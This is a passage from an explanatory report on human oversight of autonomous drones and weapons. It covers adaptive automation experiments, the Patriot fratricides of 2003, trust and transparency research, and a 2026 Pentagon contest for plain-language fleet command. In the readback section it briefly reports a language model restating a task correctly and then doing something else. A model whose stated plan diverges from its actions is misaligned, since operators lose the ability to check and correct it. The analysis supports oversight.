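2. Classifier: software turns the signal into an estimate, for example an 80% chance that the operator is overloaded.
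3. Threshold: the software compares this estimate with a limit. The limit for starting help can be higher than the limit for ending it, so that small fluctuations don't keep switching the help on and off.
4. Change of automation: the system takes over a task, or hands one back when the operator has time for it.

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) used missed events as the signal. In five-minute missions, 16 young adults watched over one drone and one ground vehicle. They had six seconds to identify each of the 20 targets the drone detected. They also had to deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle, answer radio messages and notice when an icon moved on a map.

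Each participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they had no help. In the static condition, software began identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes up to that point. Once the software took over this task, it kept it until the mission ended, so the experiment didn't test handing a task back to the participant.

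| Condition | Icon changes noticed after halfway | Questions about the situation answered correctly after halfway | Workload rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 22.6% | 29.7% | 42.5 |
| Static | 42.9% | 58.2% | 32.5 |
| Adaptive | 57.8% | 65.6% | 23.8 |

Help of either kind was clearly better than none. The comparison between static and adaptive help is less convincing than it looks, because the two were nearly always the same. Each of the 16 participants flew four adaptive missions, 64 in all, and the software switched the help on in 60 of them. In those 60, participants got the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. If they had noticed 42.9% of changes in those missions and every single change in the other four, the average would have been

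(60 × 42.9% + 4 × 100%) / 64 ≈ 46.5%

The measured average was 57.8%, so adapting the help to each person can't explain most of the gain. The rest may have come from chance or an unintended difference between the conditions.

Researchers can test whether the timing of the help matters by pairing people up. The first person's signals switch the help on and off, and the second person gets the same sequence, whatever their own state. If the first person does better, it is probably because the help came when they needed it.

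In *Performance Enhancement in a UAV Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, Wilson and Russell (2007) used a neural network to classify operators' brain and body signals and trigger help during a simulated drone task. Operators did better with this help than with no help or with help given at random times. The gain was larger when the researchers set the trigger for each operator separately instead of using a group average.

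Training a classifier also requires examples of high and low workload, which are hard to get. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised one simulated remotely piloted aircraft while wearing an eye tracker, motion trackers and other sensors. The workload values used to train the software came from a computer model of the tasks. A classifier trained on such values learns how hard the work should be according to the model, which may differ from how hard a particular operator finds it.

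### False alarms, surprises and privacy

A fairly accurate classifier can still be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Suppose the rescue leader is overloaded for 10 minutes in every 100, and the software correctly classifies 85% of the overloaded minutes and 85% of the rest. It would flag 8.5 of the 10 overloaded minutes, but also 13.5 of the other 90, so about 61% of its interventions would come when she didn't need them.

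A stricter threshold reduces this problem. If the software flags only six of the overloaded minutes and 2% of the others, the share of alarms that are false falls to 23%, but the leader gets no help in the other four overloaded minutes.

Afergan (2014) recommends this kind of caution for drone path planning, with the system adapting only when it is highly confident in its estimate. To avoid surprising users, it should change only parts of the display they have no reason to monitor. For example, it could dim the video from a drone that is flying home, but it should not reassign the one over the west bank without notice. The rule is sensible, but it limits how much the system can help, because the tasks that overload people are usually the ones they are monitoring.

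A classifier trained on one person may fail on another, or on the same person the next day. Heart rate varies with sleep, coffee and heat, and a sensor may sit slightly differently each time. A rescue team could calibrate the equipment between missions, but would hardly want to recalibrate it during a rescue.

Cook and Smallman (2013) point out in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* that using automation to monitor other automation gives the user one more system to watch. In the river search, the leader would have to track both the drones and which jobs the software had taken from her.

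Heart and eye recordings also raise privacy concerns. They might show that an operator is ill or exhausted, and an employer could use them in decisions about pay or dismissal. Software could delete the recordings as soon as it has estimated the operator's state, but then nobody could work out afterwards why a drone changed course. Automation could instead help when the operator misses events. This avoids recording the body, but it still creates a record of the operator's mistakes and reacts only after something has gone wrong.

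### Letting the operator choose

Many of these objections no longer apply if the operator decides when the automation should do more. She won't be surprised by a change she requested, and she knows things that sensors can't detect, such as when a phone call is about to end. Calling a play is one way to make that choice. In RoboFlag, mixing plays with manual control gave the best results but slightly raised workload.

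The main argument against letting operators choose is the extra workload, since choosing takes attention and an overloaded operator has none to spare. Operators also don't always choose well. In the four-hour study, participants who interacted more with the simulation found targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at following targets already found, because new instructions interrupted the automatic tracking.

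A reasonable compromise is for the leader to choose the rules before the mission. She might allow the software to take over the search pattern if she misses two alerts in a row, but never to move a drone closer to the school. The software can then help without waiting for her, and she knows in advance what it may do.

### Directing attention with gaze and vibration

A less drastic kind of help draws the operator's attention to something and leaves the decision to her. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this on 25 military students. Each student commanded a mission to protect a convoy, in which three computer-simulated operators flew three drones. An eye tracker followed the student's gaze on the main map display. If the student failed to notice a critical change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software showed a warning message, a colour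 change or a blinking box. It showed nothing if the student was already looking at the right place.

The students performed significantly better with the cues than without them, and 88% said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any. This is promising for operators who dislike repeated reminders. But the comparison condition had no cues, so the result doesn't show that the eye tracker was necessary. A simple flash after every critical change might have worked as well, at least until people learned to ignore it.

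Gaze was also hard to interpret as a measure of performance. Students who looked longer and more often at critical areas tended to score lower, possibly because they were having trouble understanding what they saw. The eye tracker was also sometimes unreliable. Jei and colleagues calibrated it before every trial but still had to discard the data from two students' trials with the cues.

Vibration can reach an operator who isn't looking at the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* by Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone as other vehicles converged on it. They had camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, or both. They rated their awareness of the situation higher with the vest than with the camera views alone, and their workload did not rise. The drone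 was harder to monitor than the car because hazards could also come from above and below.

Surprisingly, the vest also scored higher than the camera views when the screens were switched off, even though it can signal that a vehicle is coming from the left but not what it is or whether it will turn away. Wang and colleagues note earlier evidence that this rating method reflects people's confidence more closely than their knowledge, so the vest may have made people feel better informed than they were. It would be a good way to get the leader's attention, but a poor substitute for the map.

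### When to ask a busy operator

A clarification question adds to the demands on an operator's attention, so its timing matters as well as its wording. In an interview with Avionics (2005), the US Navy officer Dylan Schmorrow described a system that estimated whether a soldier was busy with something that needed attention. If so, it held back low- and medium-priority messages but still delivered urgent ones. Such a system could also change the form of a message, for example by speaking to a driver whose eyes were fully occupied.

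Priority alone doesn't settle how long a question can wait. A drone's software could compare the cost of a delay with the cost of interrupting, and ask at once if

cost per minute of delay × minutes until the operator is free > cost of interrupting now − cost of interrupting later

Suppose the leader is giving directions to an ambulance crew by phone. Interrupting her would waste five minutes, because she would have to start again, but answering after the call would take her half a minute. If each minute of waiting delays the search by a minute, the drone should wait when the call has less than four and a half minutes left and ask at once when it has more. The drone can reduce the delay by starting on the clear part of the order.

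The software will seldom be able to predict how long a leader's call will last, but it can look for natural breaks, such as the end of a call or the moment after she sends a message, when she has less to keep in mind. Its questions should also give enough context for someone who has been thinking about something else. If she last looked at a drone ten minutes ago, she might have to check the map to answer "Which bridge?", but she could answer "Drone 3 has found two bridges. Search near the road bridge or the footbridge?" without it.

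Interrupting an absent-minded operator, by contrast, does little harm, but she may not see the question. If an eye tracker shows that she hasn't looked at it after a few seconds, the system can add a sound or a vibration. The question should require a choice, not just a click on "OK". If the answer depends on recent events, alerting her a little earlier would also help, so that she can look over the map before deciding.

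### When no answer comes

Some questions will go unanswered even when they are well timed, and the drone's battery limits how long it can wait for a reply. If it has 14 minutes of charge, needs four to fly home and keeps three in reserve, it can wait for seven. The software could repeat the question aloud after one minute, send it to a second member of the team after two, and bring the drone home after seven.

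Flying home is only one possible default. If both readings of the order are safe, the drone might do more good by searching the more likely bridge after two minutes than by hovering for another five. The team can agree on this beforehand, but if they haven't, the software shouldn't treat silence as permission.

In an emergency there may be no time to ask the operator. Some fighter aircraft have software that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted. The software doesn't have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious or looking at the wrong instrument, because the right action is the same in both cases. A drone heading for a power line could use a similar rule and stop before asking the operator.

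When the leader returns to the screen, it should first show her any decision the drone made while she wasn't answering, or she may assume that the drone is still waiting at the bridge.

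## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on operator trust

Operators can watch their screens closely and still rely too much on what the software shows them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The crews were mostly doing what the Army had trained them to do.

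A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its software follows each object in the air as a "track" and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado: one minute to decide

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. They fired in self-defence, as their rules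 allowed.

The software's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The symbol showed the Patriot crew the software's classification, but not how broad the criteria were.

The crew's one obvious check was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio system that prompts an aircraft to identify itself. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. But the software already treated a missing reply as a sign of a missile, so a crew that took it as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice.

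The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats and did not concentrate on those specific to Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm.

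### The F/A-18: an order with two meanings

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before a battery fired. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so they could not fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied both shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains how this workaround contributed to the second, on 2 April.

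In his account, radio interference produced a false track, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters only wanted the batteries to prepare, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the software was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. The director either didn't know the batteries were in this mode or forgot what it meant. The interceptor then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

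The order was ambiguous because the director used "ready" to mean "prepare", while the machine would respond to it by firing. A rule like KnowNo's would not have caught this, because the software had only one interpretation of "ready", which would not have triggered a request for clarification.

The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told headquarters, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version nobody misunderstood an order. Hawley's account seems more complete because it explains how operators could mistake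 a jet for a much faster missile, which the summary doesn't. But he was writing 14 years later, and the two accounts differ on whether headquarters meant to fire.

Matching reports are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 100 before any report, and a report is 20 times as likely if there is a missile as if there isn't. One report raises the odds to 1 to 5. A second, independent report raises them to 4 to 1. If the same interference caused both reports, the odds stay at 1 to 5. A crew that sees two stations agree can't easily tell whether their reports are independent.

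### Which causes each account stresses

US Central Command, which ran the war, gave the narrowest explanation for the Tornado shootdown. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but it listed other contributing factors: the software's criteria, the rules for firing, the Patriot crew's training and isolation, and the planning of aircraft routes. It also criticised the British side for giving aircrew misleading instructions about flying without IFF.

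The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, was more concerned with how well Patriot suited the war. The system was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust its software. The board thought this would be right for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Even if the software had misclassified only one friendly flight in 20,000, it would have produced about two false alarms. US batteries fired 11 times, twice at friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new displays, software and training.

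Hawley traces the problem to decisions made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where firing by mistake was an acceptable risk. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation": designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, without checking whether people can do it. The Army's own tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this wasn't included in operators' training. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also convinced many in the Army that they could trust the system.

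Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in being right, but the Army's own board of inquiry also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. The accounts are mostly compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Repairing the transponders would have saved the Tornado but, if Hawley is right, not the F/A-18, whose shootdown began with a false track and an order that the machine carried out in a way the director didn't intend.

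### Calibration, misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust. A crew with one minute to act may rely on software it doubts, and an operator who trusts a planner may be too busy to switch it on.

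Poorly calibrated trust either exceeds the machine's abilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust). Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, two kinds of failure that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation where it isn't reliable enough. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course until the ship ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers.

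Trust can be about right on average and still not help the operator, so Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. If the rescue leader expects her drones to find six people in ten on open water and five in ten under trees, when the true figures are nine and three, she has noticed the difference but greatly underestimated it. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Patriot crews had good reason to trust the system to hit ballistic missiles, since the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending and probably stopped every one. That record provided very little evidence about whether the software could tell a missile from an aircraft.

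According to Lee and See, trust rests on three kinds of information:

- Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it so far.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

The Patriot crews' trust was based mostly on the system's performance. If they had understood its process, they would have known that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad and that a missing IFF reply counted towards meeting them. If they had understood its purpose, they would have known that the automatic mode came from a system for nuclear war. Trust tends to be more stable when it has several bases. If it is based only on a good record, it can collapse after one failure.

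After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley objects that there is often no time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. This looks like a swing from misuse to disuse, though it was easier to defend than most disuse. Nobody knew at the time how to make the system safer, and the restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came.

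Operators should not simply trust automation less. Lee and See cite an experiment on automation whose reliability stayed constant, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. The result was unexpected. Trusting people may adjust their trust more readily when the machine's ability changes, but Lee and See think this explanation needs more research.

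### Three levels of transparency

If poor trust comes from missing information, the obvious remedy is to show more of it. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what a machine should show its operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes its three levels, which might look like this for a drone at the river:

| Level | What the machine shows | Example |
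|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plan | "Drone 2 will search the east bank next." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "The west bank is in fog, and the school limits the route." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | "Finished in 9 minutes, with a 70% chance of seeing anyone there." |

The second level lets an operator find a faulty premise. If the leader knows the school is empty today, she can tell the drone to ignore it. Without the explanation, she would see only an oddly shaped route.

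In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model with people directing a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the agent's plans, the second added its reasons, and the third added its predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the plan the agent ranked best was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

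To be right every time, a participant therefore had to accept the top plan in five missions and reject it in three. Someone who always accepted it would be right 62.5% of the time. Performance and trust both rose with each level of transparency. Workload and response time did not, which is surprising because participants had more to read.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret than the rise in performance. The agent was wrong equally often with every display, so higher trust was not in itself an improvement. Chen's group suggests that an agent can earn trust in its ability to recognise its limits by showing when it is uncertain, which would be a good reason to trust it more. But people might also trust a fuller display simply because it looks more competent, and a trust rating alone can't show which reason applies.

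### When explanations don't help

The benefits are less consistent in other experiments. Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that showing people the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors improved trust and target classification, but also slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The extra information may have been harder to use in that experiment, or the task may have left less spare time.

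Another experiment used a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a display that came in four versions. When the display showed predictions along with the robot's plans and reasons, participants were better able to understand its behaviour and anticipate what it would do next, without a higher workload. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. The effects were modest, since the choice of display accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust ratings.

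Some explanations make people less careful. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. Participants saw none of the agent's reasoning, some of it, or more. In the first experiment, seeing the reasoning made people less likely to accept recommendations uncritically, but adding ambiguous detail made them more likely to do so and worsened their performance and the calibration of their trust. In the second experiment, participants knew more about their surroundings, and the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

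Plausibly, a reason helps when the operator can check it against other information. Mercado's participants had information that contradicted the bad plans, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was largely cut off from such information. Adding "descending fast, no IFF reply" to the display would have given the crew two true statements in support of a false conclusion, and might have made them more confident. "These criteria also fit an aircraft on its way to land" would have been far more useful, because it would have named the alternative.

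*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* addresses automation bias, in which people defer to a system even when they have evidence against it. Testing for this bias requires giving people some wrong advice, because well-founded trust can't be distinguished from blind trust if the system is always right. The tests of exaggerated arm movements included no wrong advice.

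### Stating the order back

A machine can also give a readback, stating how it has interpreted an order before it acts. People usually find it easier to correct a concrete proposal than to think of everything in advance. The rescue leader might never think to specify a distance from the school, but if the screen shows "Search both banks to the weir until dusk, keeping 50 metres from the school", she may see at once that the programmer's default of 50 metres is too close, and she can change it.

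Like a soldier's backbrief, a readback has to state the consequences of the order, not just repeat its words. If the Patriot software had replied "Launchers to ready", the tactical director would have agreed. The reply "Launchers will fire at this track as soon as they are ready" would have exposed the misunderstanding, provided the director saw it in time. In Chen's model, the first reply is level 1 and the second is level 3.

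The statement must also come from the plan the machine will carry out, because a language model can restate a task correctly and then do something else, as the model with the two phones did. A route drawn from the drone's flight commands is safer than a paragraph about what the drone will do.

People tend to stop reading the readback when it is nearly always right. Suppose the leader gives 40 orders a day and the software misreads one in 500. She will see about one mistake every 12 or 13 days, after approving hundreds of correct readings with the same button. More accurate software makes this problem worse, because mistakes become rarer and she gets less practice at finding them. She is also more likely to miss a mistake when she is short of time or when only one number in a long message has changed.

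Designers can reduce the number of readbacks and make each one easier to check. A drone could fly a familiar route without confirmation but request it before going near the school. The screen could highlight only what the software has added or changed since the last order. During practice, the team could insert a few wrong readbacks to see whether the leader catches them. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted training with "unbriefed surprises", a phrase Hawley quotes from its full report.

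Patriot later gained a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It would have given the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown the pause that the standby workaround failed to provide. But consent protects people only if the operator has the knowledge and time to refuse. Hawley reports that some units received better training equipment, but teaching methods hardly changed. By 2017, the Army was teaching crews to question the software's classifications, yet similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. In his view, an automated system with an undertrained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the crew has to press buttons to operate it.

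### Teammates or tools

Researchers disagree about whether to call such machines teammates. In 2004 Gary Klein, who collected the intent statements, and his colleagues described what automation would need to be a "team player". It should take part in a basic agreement to work towards shared goals, and give warning when it can no longer do so. People and machines should be able to predict and redirect each other's actions, and they should keep checking that they share the knowledge the job depends on.

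The Patriot system did badly by these standards. The director in Hawley's account couldn't predict what a ready launcher would do, and nothing revealed that the software's model of the situation differed from headquarters' understanding of it. Automatic mode also gave crews few chances to change the course of an engagement. Each part on its own was more or less working as designed, and Klein's list helps identify what was missing between the people and the machine.

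The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools instead of treating machines as colleagues, because machines are not people. He says designers who use the colleague metaphor tend to imitate human behaviour when they could be giving users better controls, and that the metaphor can blur who is responsible for the result. He also argues that more automation does not have to mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer sees a preview and decides when to take the picture.

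The two sides would ask for many of the same features. The camera's preview makes the machine predictable, and its controls make it easy to redirect. They differ more over whether the machine should also monitor the person. Chen's group extended its model in this direction, so that people and machines would inform each other, and the squad robot's display showed the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing. This would be useful when an order is unclear, because a soldier could correct a mistaken estimate before the robot acted on it, which wouldn't be possible with a tool that only responded to its controls.

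Shneiderman's warning about the word "teammate" is still persuasive. Lee and See describe evidence that people respond to computers socially and prefer software whose phrasing matches their own personality. Trust in a colleague can rest on goodwill, but trust in a machine can rest only on the purpose its designers had in mind, and the Army was using Patriot's automatic mode in conditions for which it was never intended. It therefore seems best to build machines that meet most of Klein's requirements without describing them to operators as teammates.

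Responsibility is the other reason for caution. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training, and Central Command announced in 2004 that it would discipline nobody. A board could share the blame more fairly by also considering the people outside the control station who chose the automatic mode, wrote the criteria and shortened the training.

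## The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator: the Pentagon's 2026 contest for plain-language command

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an officer gave a short order in plain English and the launchers did something the officer hadn't intended. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in awards, for software that would let commanders direct unmanned vehicles in plain English. The "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" would turn speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles.

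### How the contest works

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which carries on an earlier drone programme called Replicator. According to the DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), companies had until 25 January to apply. Those selected work through a series of "sprints", each covering a harder part of the problem. Companies that fail a sprint are eliminated, and none can join after the first. Those that succeed can go straight to follow-on contracts.

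Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reports that, under the applicant guidance, entrants had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and the later stages were to follow over about six months. The contest has taken longer. On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that it would publish the results when the contest is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

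The software has to work with many kinds of vehicle. According to NextGen Defense, it must also combine data from the whole fleet in real time and stay within limits the operator sets. Frank Donovan, the general who then led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, "not by clicking through menus". IMPACT's operators, by contrast, called nearly all their plays with a mouse, though their speech software was poor.

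Little is public about the entrants. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence technology companies that the Pentagon had selected. Some products already do part of the job. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* gives the example of defence company Anduril's Lattice, which combines sensor data and lets operators direct autonomous systems at a high level, though not mainly in plain language.

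The organisations around the contest have changed since January. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a single manager for unmanned systems, and in September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operation. Max Strasiser, one of the memo's two signatories, had also spoken for the orchestrator in the announcement 11 days earlier. None of the deadlines Vincent lists is for the contest.

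### The sample order, phrase by phrase

The guidance includes examples of orders the software should handle. In one, the vehicles must "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking". The only exception is if "a threat crosses Line Bravo". A soldier would probably find this order clear.

Suppose the commander gives the order to four unmanned boats and a small unmanned aeroplane watching a river mouth. Line Bravo is drawn across the water on the commander's chart.

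| Phrase | What the software can work out | What it may have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold position" | Where each vehicle is when the order arrives | How far it may drift, and whether it may move out of a ship's way |
| "Conserve battery" | Which equipment it can slow down or switch off | How much charge to keep, and for what |
| "Wait for further tasking" | That it should listen for new orders | Whose orders count, and what to do if none come |
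| "Unless" | That a crossing ends the waiting | What to do then, and whether the vehicles may leave their positions |
| "A threat" | Which objects fit criteria set before the mission | What to do about an object that fits only some of them |
| "Crosses" | When an object has moved from one side to the other | Whether direction matters, and whether something already across counts |
| "Line Bravo" | Where the line is on its own chart | Whether the commander has moved the line since |

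The first two phrases conflict slightly. The aeroplane can't stop, so it has to circle, and a boat has to run its motor against the current to stay in place. Suppose it takes 400 watts to keep a boat within 5 metres of its position and 150 watts to keep it within 50. A 6 kilowatt-hour battery would last 15 hours in the first case and 40 in the second. The commander may not care about an extra 45 metres of drift in open water, but would care a great deal beside a minefield.

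Saving power also makes it harder to detect a threat. Suppose a boat's radar covers 600 metres on each side of Line Bravo, and the fastest raider travels at 20 metres per second. The raider spends 600/20 = 30 seconds on each side, so the radar must sweep at least every 30 seconds to detect it both before and after it crosses. If a sweep takes three seconds, the radar can be off 90% of the time. Switching it off for longer would save more power, but the radar might then detect the raider only once, which wouldn't show which way it was going.

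A sensible default could settle these details. More seriously, the commander hasn't said what the vehicles should do when a threat crosses the line. They could report it, follow it, block its way or retreat, and armed boats could fire at it. They also need instructions on how many should respond, since the line is unguarded if all four boats chase the first raider.

A statement of intent would help here. If the purpose is to give the harbour early warning, the boats should report the raider and stay to watch for a second. If the purpose is to protect a ferry, one boat might have to move between the raider and the ferry.

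Another sample order, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", is much easier because echelon left is a standard formation, in which each vehicle is behind and to the left of the one ahead. The software only has to supply the spacing and speed, much as it would for a named play.

### Keeping the gaps visible

A language model asked for a complete plan may simply invent a response to the raider, since RoboAbstention found that models often act on incomplete instructions. OrbitTAMP, a published planning system, avoids this by parsing a command into a partial mission specification and leaving the gaps visible. In the temporal logic that Quartey recommends for household robots, a partial specification of the sample order might be:

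- (hold position and save battery) W (new order or crossing)
- if crossing, then [no action given]

W stands for "weak until". The condition on the left must stay true until one of the events on the right happens, or indefinitely if none does. An ordinary "until" would be a mistranslation because it requires one of those events to happen eventually, so the software would record a quiet night with no raiders and no new orders as a failed mission.

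The first line also depends on how far "unless" reaches. It assumes that a crossing frees the boats from all three instructions. On another reading, a crossing ends only the waiting, and the boats must still hold position and save power:

- (hold position and save battery) W (new order)

Only the first reading would let a boat chase the raider. The answer to one question could fill in the missing action and show which reading the commander meant. The software could ask, "If a threat crosses Line Bravo, should the boats stay and report it, or should one of them follow it?"

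Once the gap is marked, ordinary software can reject the mission until the action is filled in. This check works even if the language model flags no uncertainty, but it catches only missing values, not wrong ones. If the software links "a threat" to criteria that also fit fishing boats, the mission passes because the field is filled. The screen should therefore show the criteria themselves, which the Patriot crew needed to see when a Tornado jet fitted the description of a missile.

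There is less evidence on how well people command several vehicles this way. Maritime Magazines describes studies in which one operator gives general guidance to a supervisory agent, which then assigns roles to a team of underwater vehicles. The closest test with measured results is probably still IMPACT, but its operators hardly used speech, so it is weak evidence about spoken orders that contain an "unless".

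### When nobody can answer

The contest's guidance requires the orchestrator to work when communications come and go, and warns that it may eventually have to run with no connection to the cloud. An enemy may jam the radio, or a hill may block its signal. A boat that is cut off can still detect that an order is ambiguous, but it can't ask anyone to clarify it.

The software therefore has to ask while it still has a link, about events that haven't happened yet. It can't ask about everything, but a version of the expected-cost rule shows which questions are worth asking in advance:

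chance of the event × chance of having no contact then × cost of guessing > cost of asking now

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a raider crosses the line and a 40% chance that the radio is down when it does. If a question takes the commander half a minute, it is worth asking when guessing would, on average, do more harm than losing 0.5/(0.10 × 0.40) = 12.5 minutes of the commander's time. Letting a raider into the harbour is far worse than that. A question about which way the boats should face while waiting probably isn't worth asking.

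The commander's answer also has to work without a radio. If the answer is "Stay and report it" and the radio is down, the boat will detect the raider going past but be unable to report it. The boat needs a second instruction, such as moving towards the harbour until it has a signal. Moving would break the order to hold position, so the commander should decide beforehand whether to allow it.

The guidance requires that the operator have a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". An ordinary map display can easily create such assumptions. If a boat that can travel at 8 metres per second was last in contact ten minutes ago, it could be anywhere within 4.8 km of its last known position, but the map still shows it there. The operator may press "return", see the word "sent" and assume that the boat is on its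 way home.

Even a missing acknowledgement is hard to interpret. Suppose each message has an independent 70% chance of getting through, and the operator sends an order once. Then

- order and acknowledgement both arrive: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%
- order arrives but acknowledgement is lost: 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%
- order is lost: 30%

If no acknowledgement comes back, the chance that the boat received the order is 21/(21 + 30), or about 41%. A screen that shows "order failed" would often be wrong. An operator who believes it and sends a second boat may end up with two boats in the same place.

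A better display would read, "Boat 3: last contact 10 minutes ago. It will follow any threat that crosses Line Bravo. Your order to return is unconfirmed." The display would also show the area the boat could have reached since then, instead of a single point. Orders should have an expiry time too, because if an order to chase a raider arrives 40 minutes late, the boat could do harm by chasing whatever is nearest.

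Donovan said in the DIU announcement that the human must always have "a clear understanding" of what the system is doing and why. No display can provide this for a boat that is out of contact. The guidance sets a more realistic standard, because the operator of such a boat can still know what it was told to do and that nobody can currently stop it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

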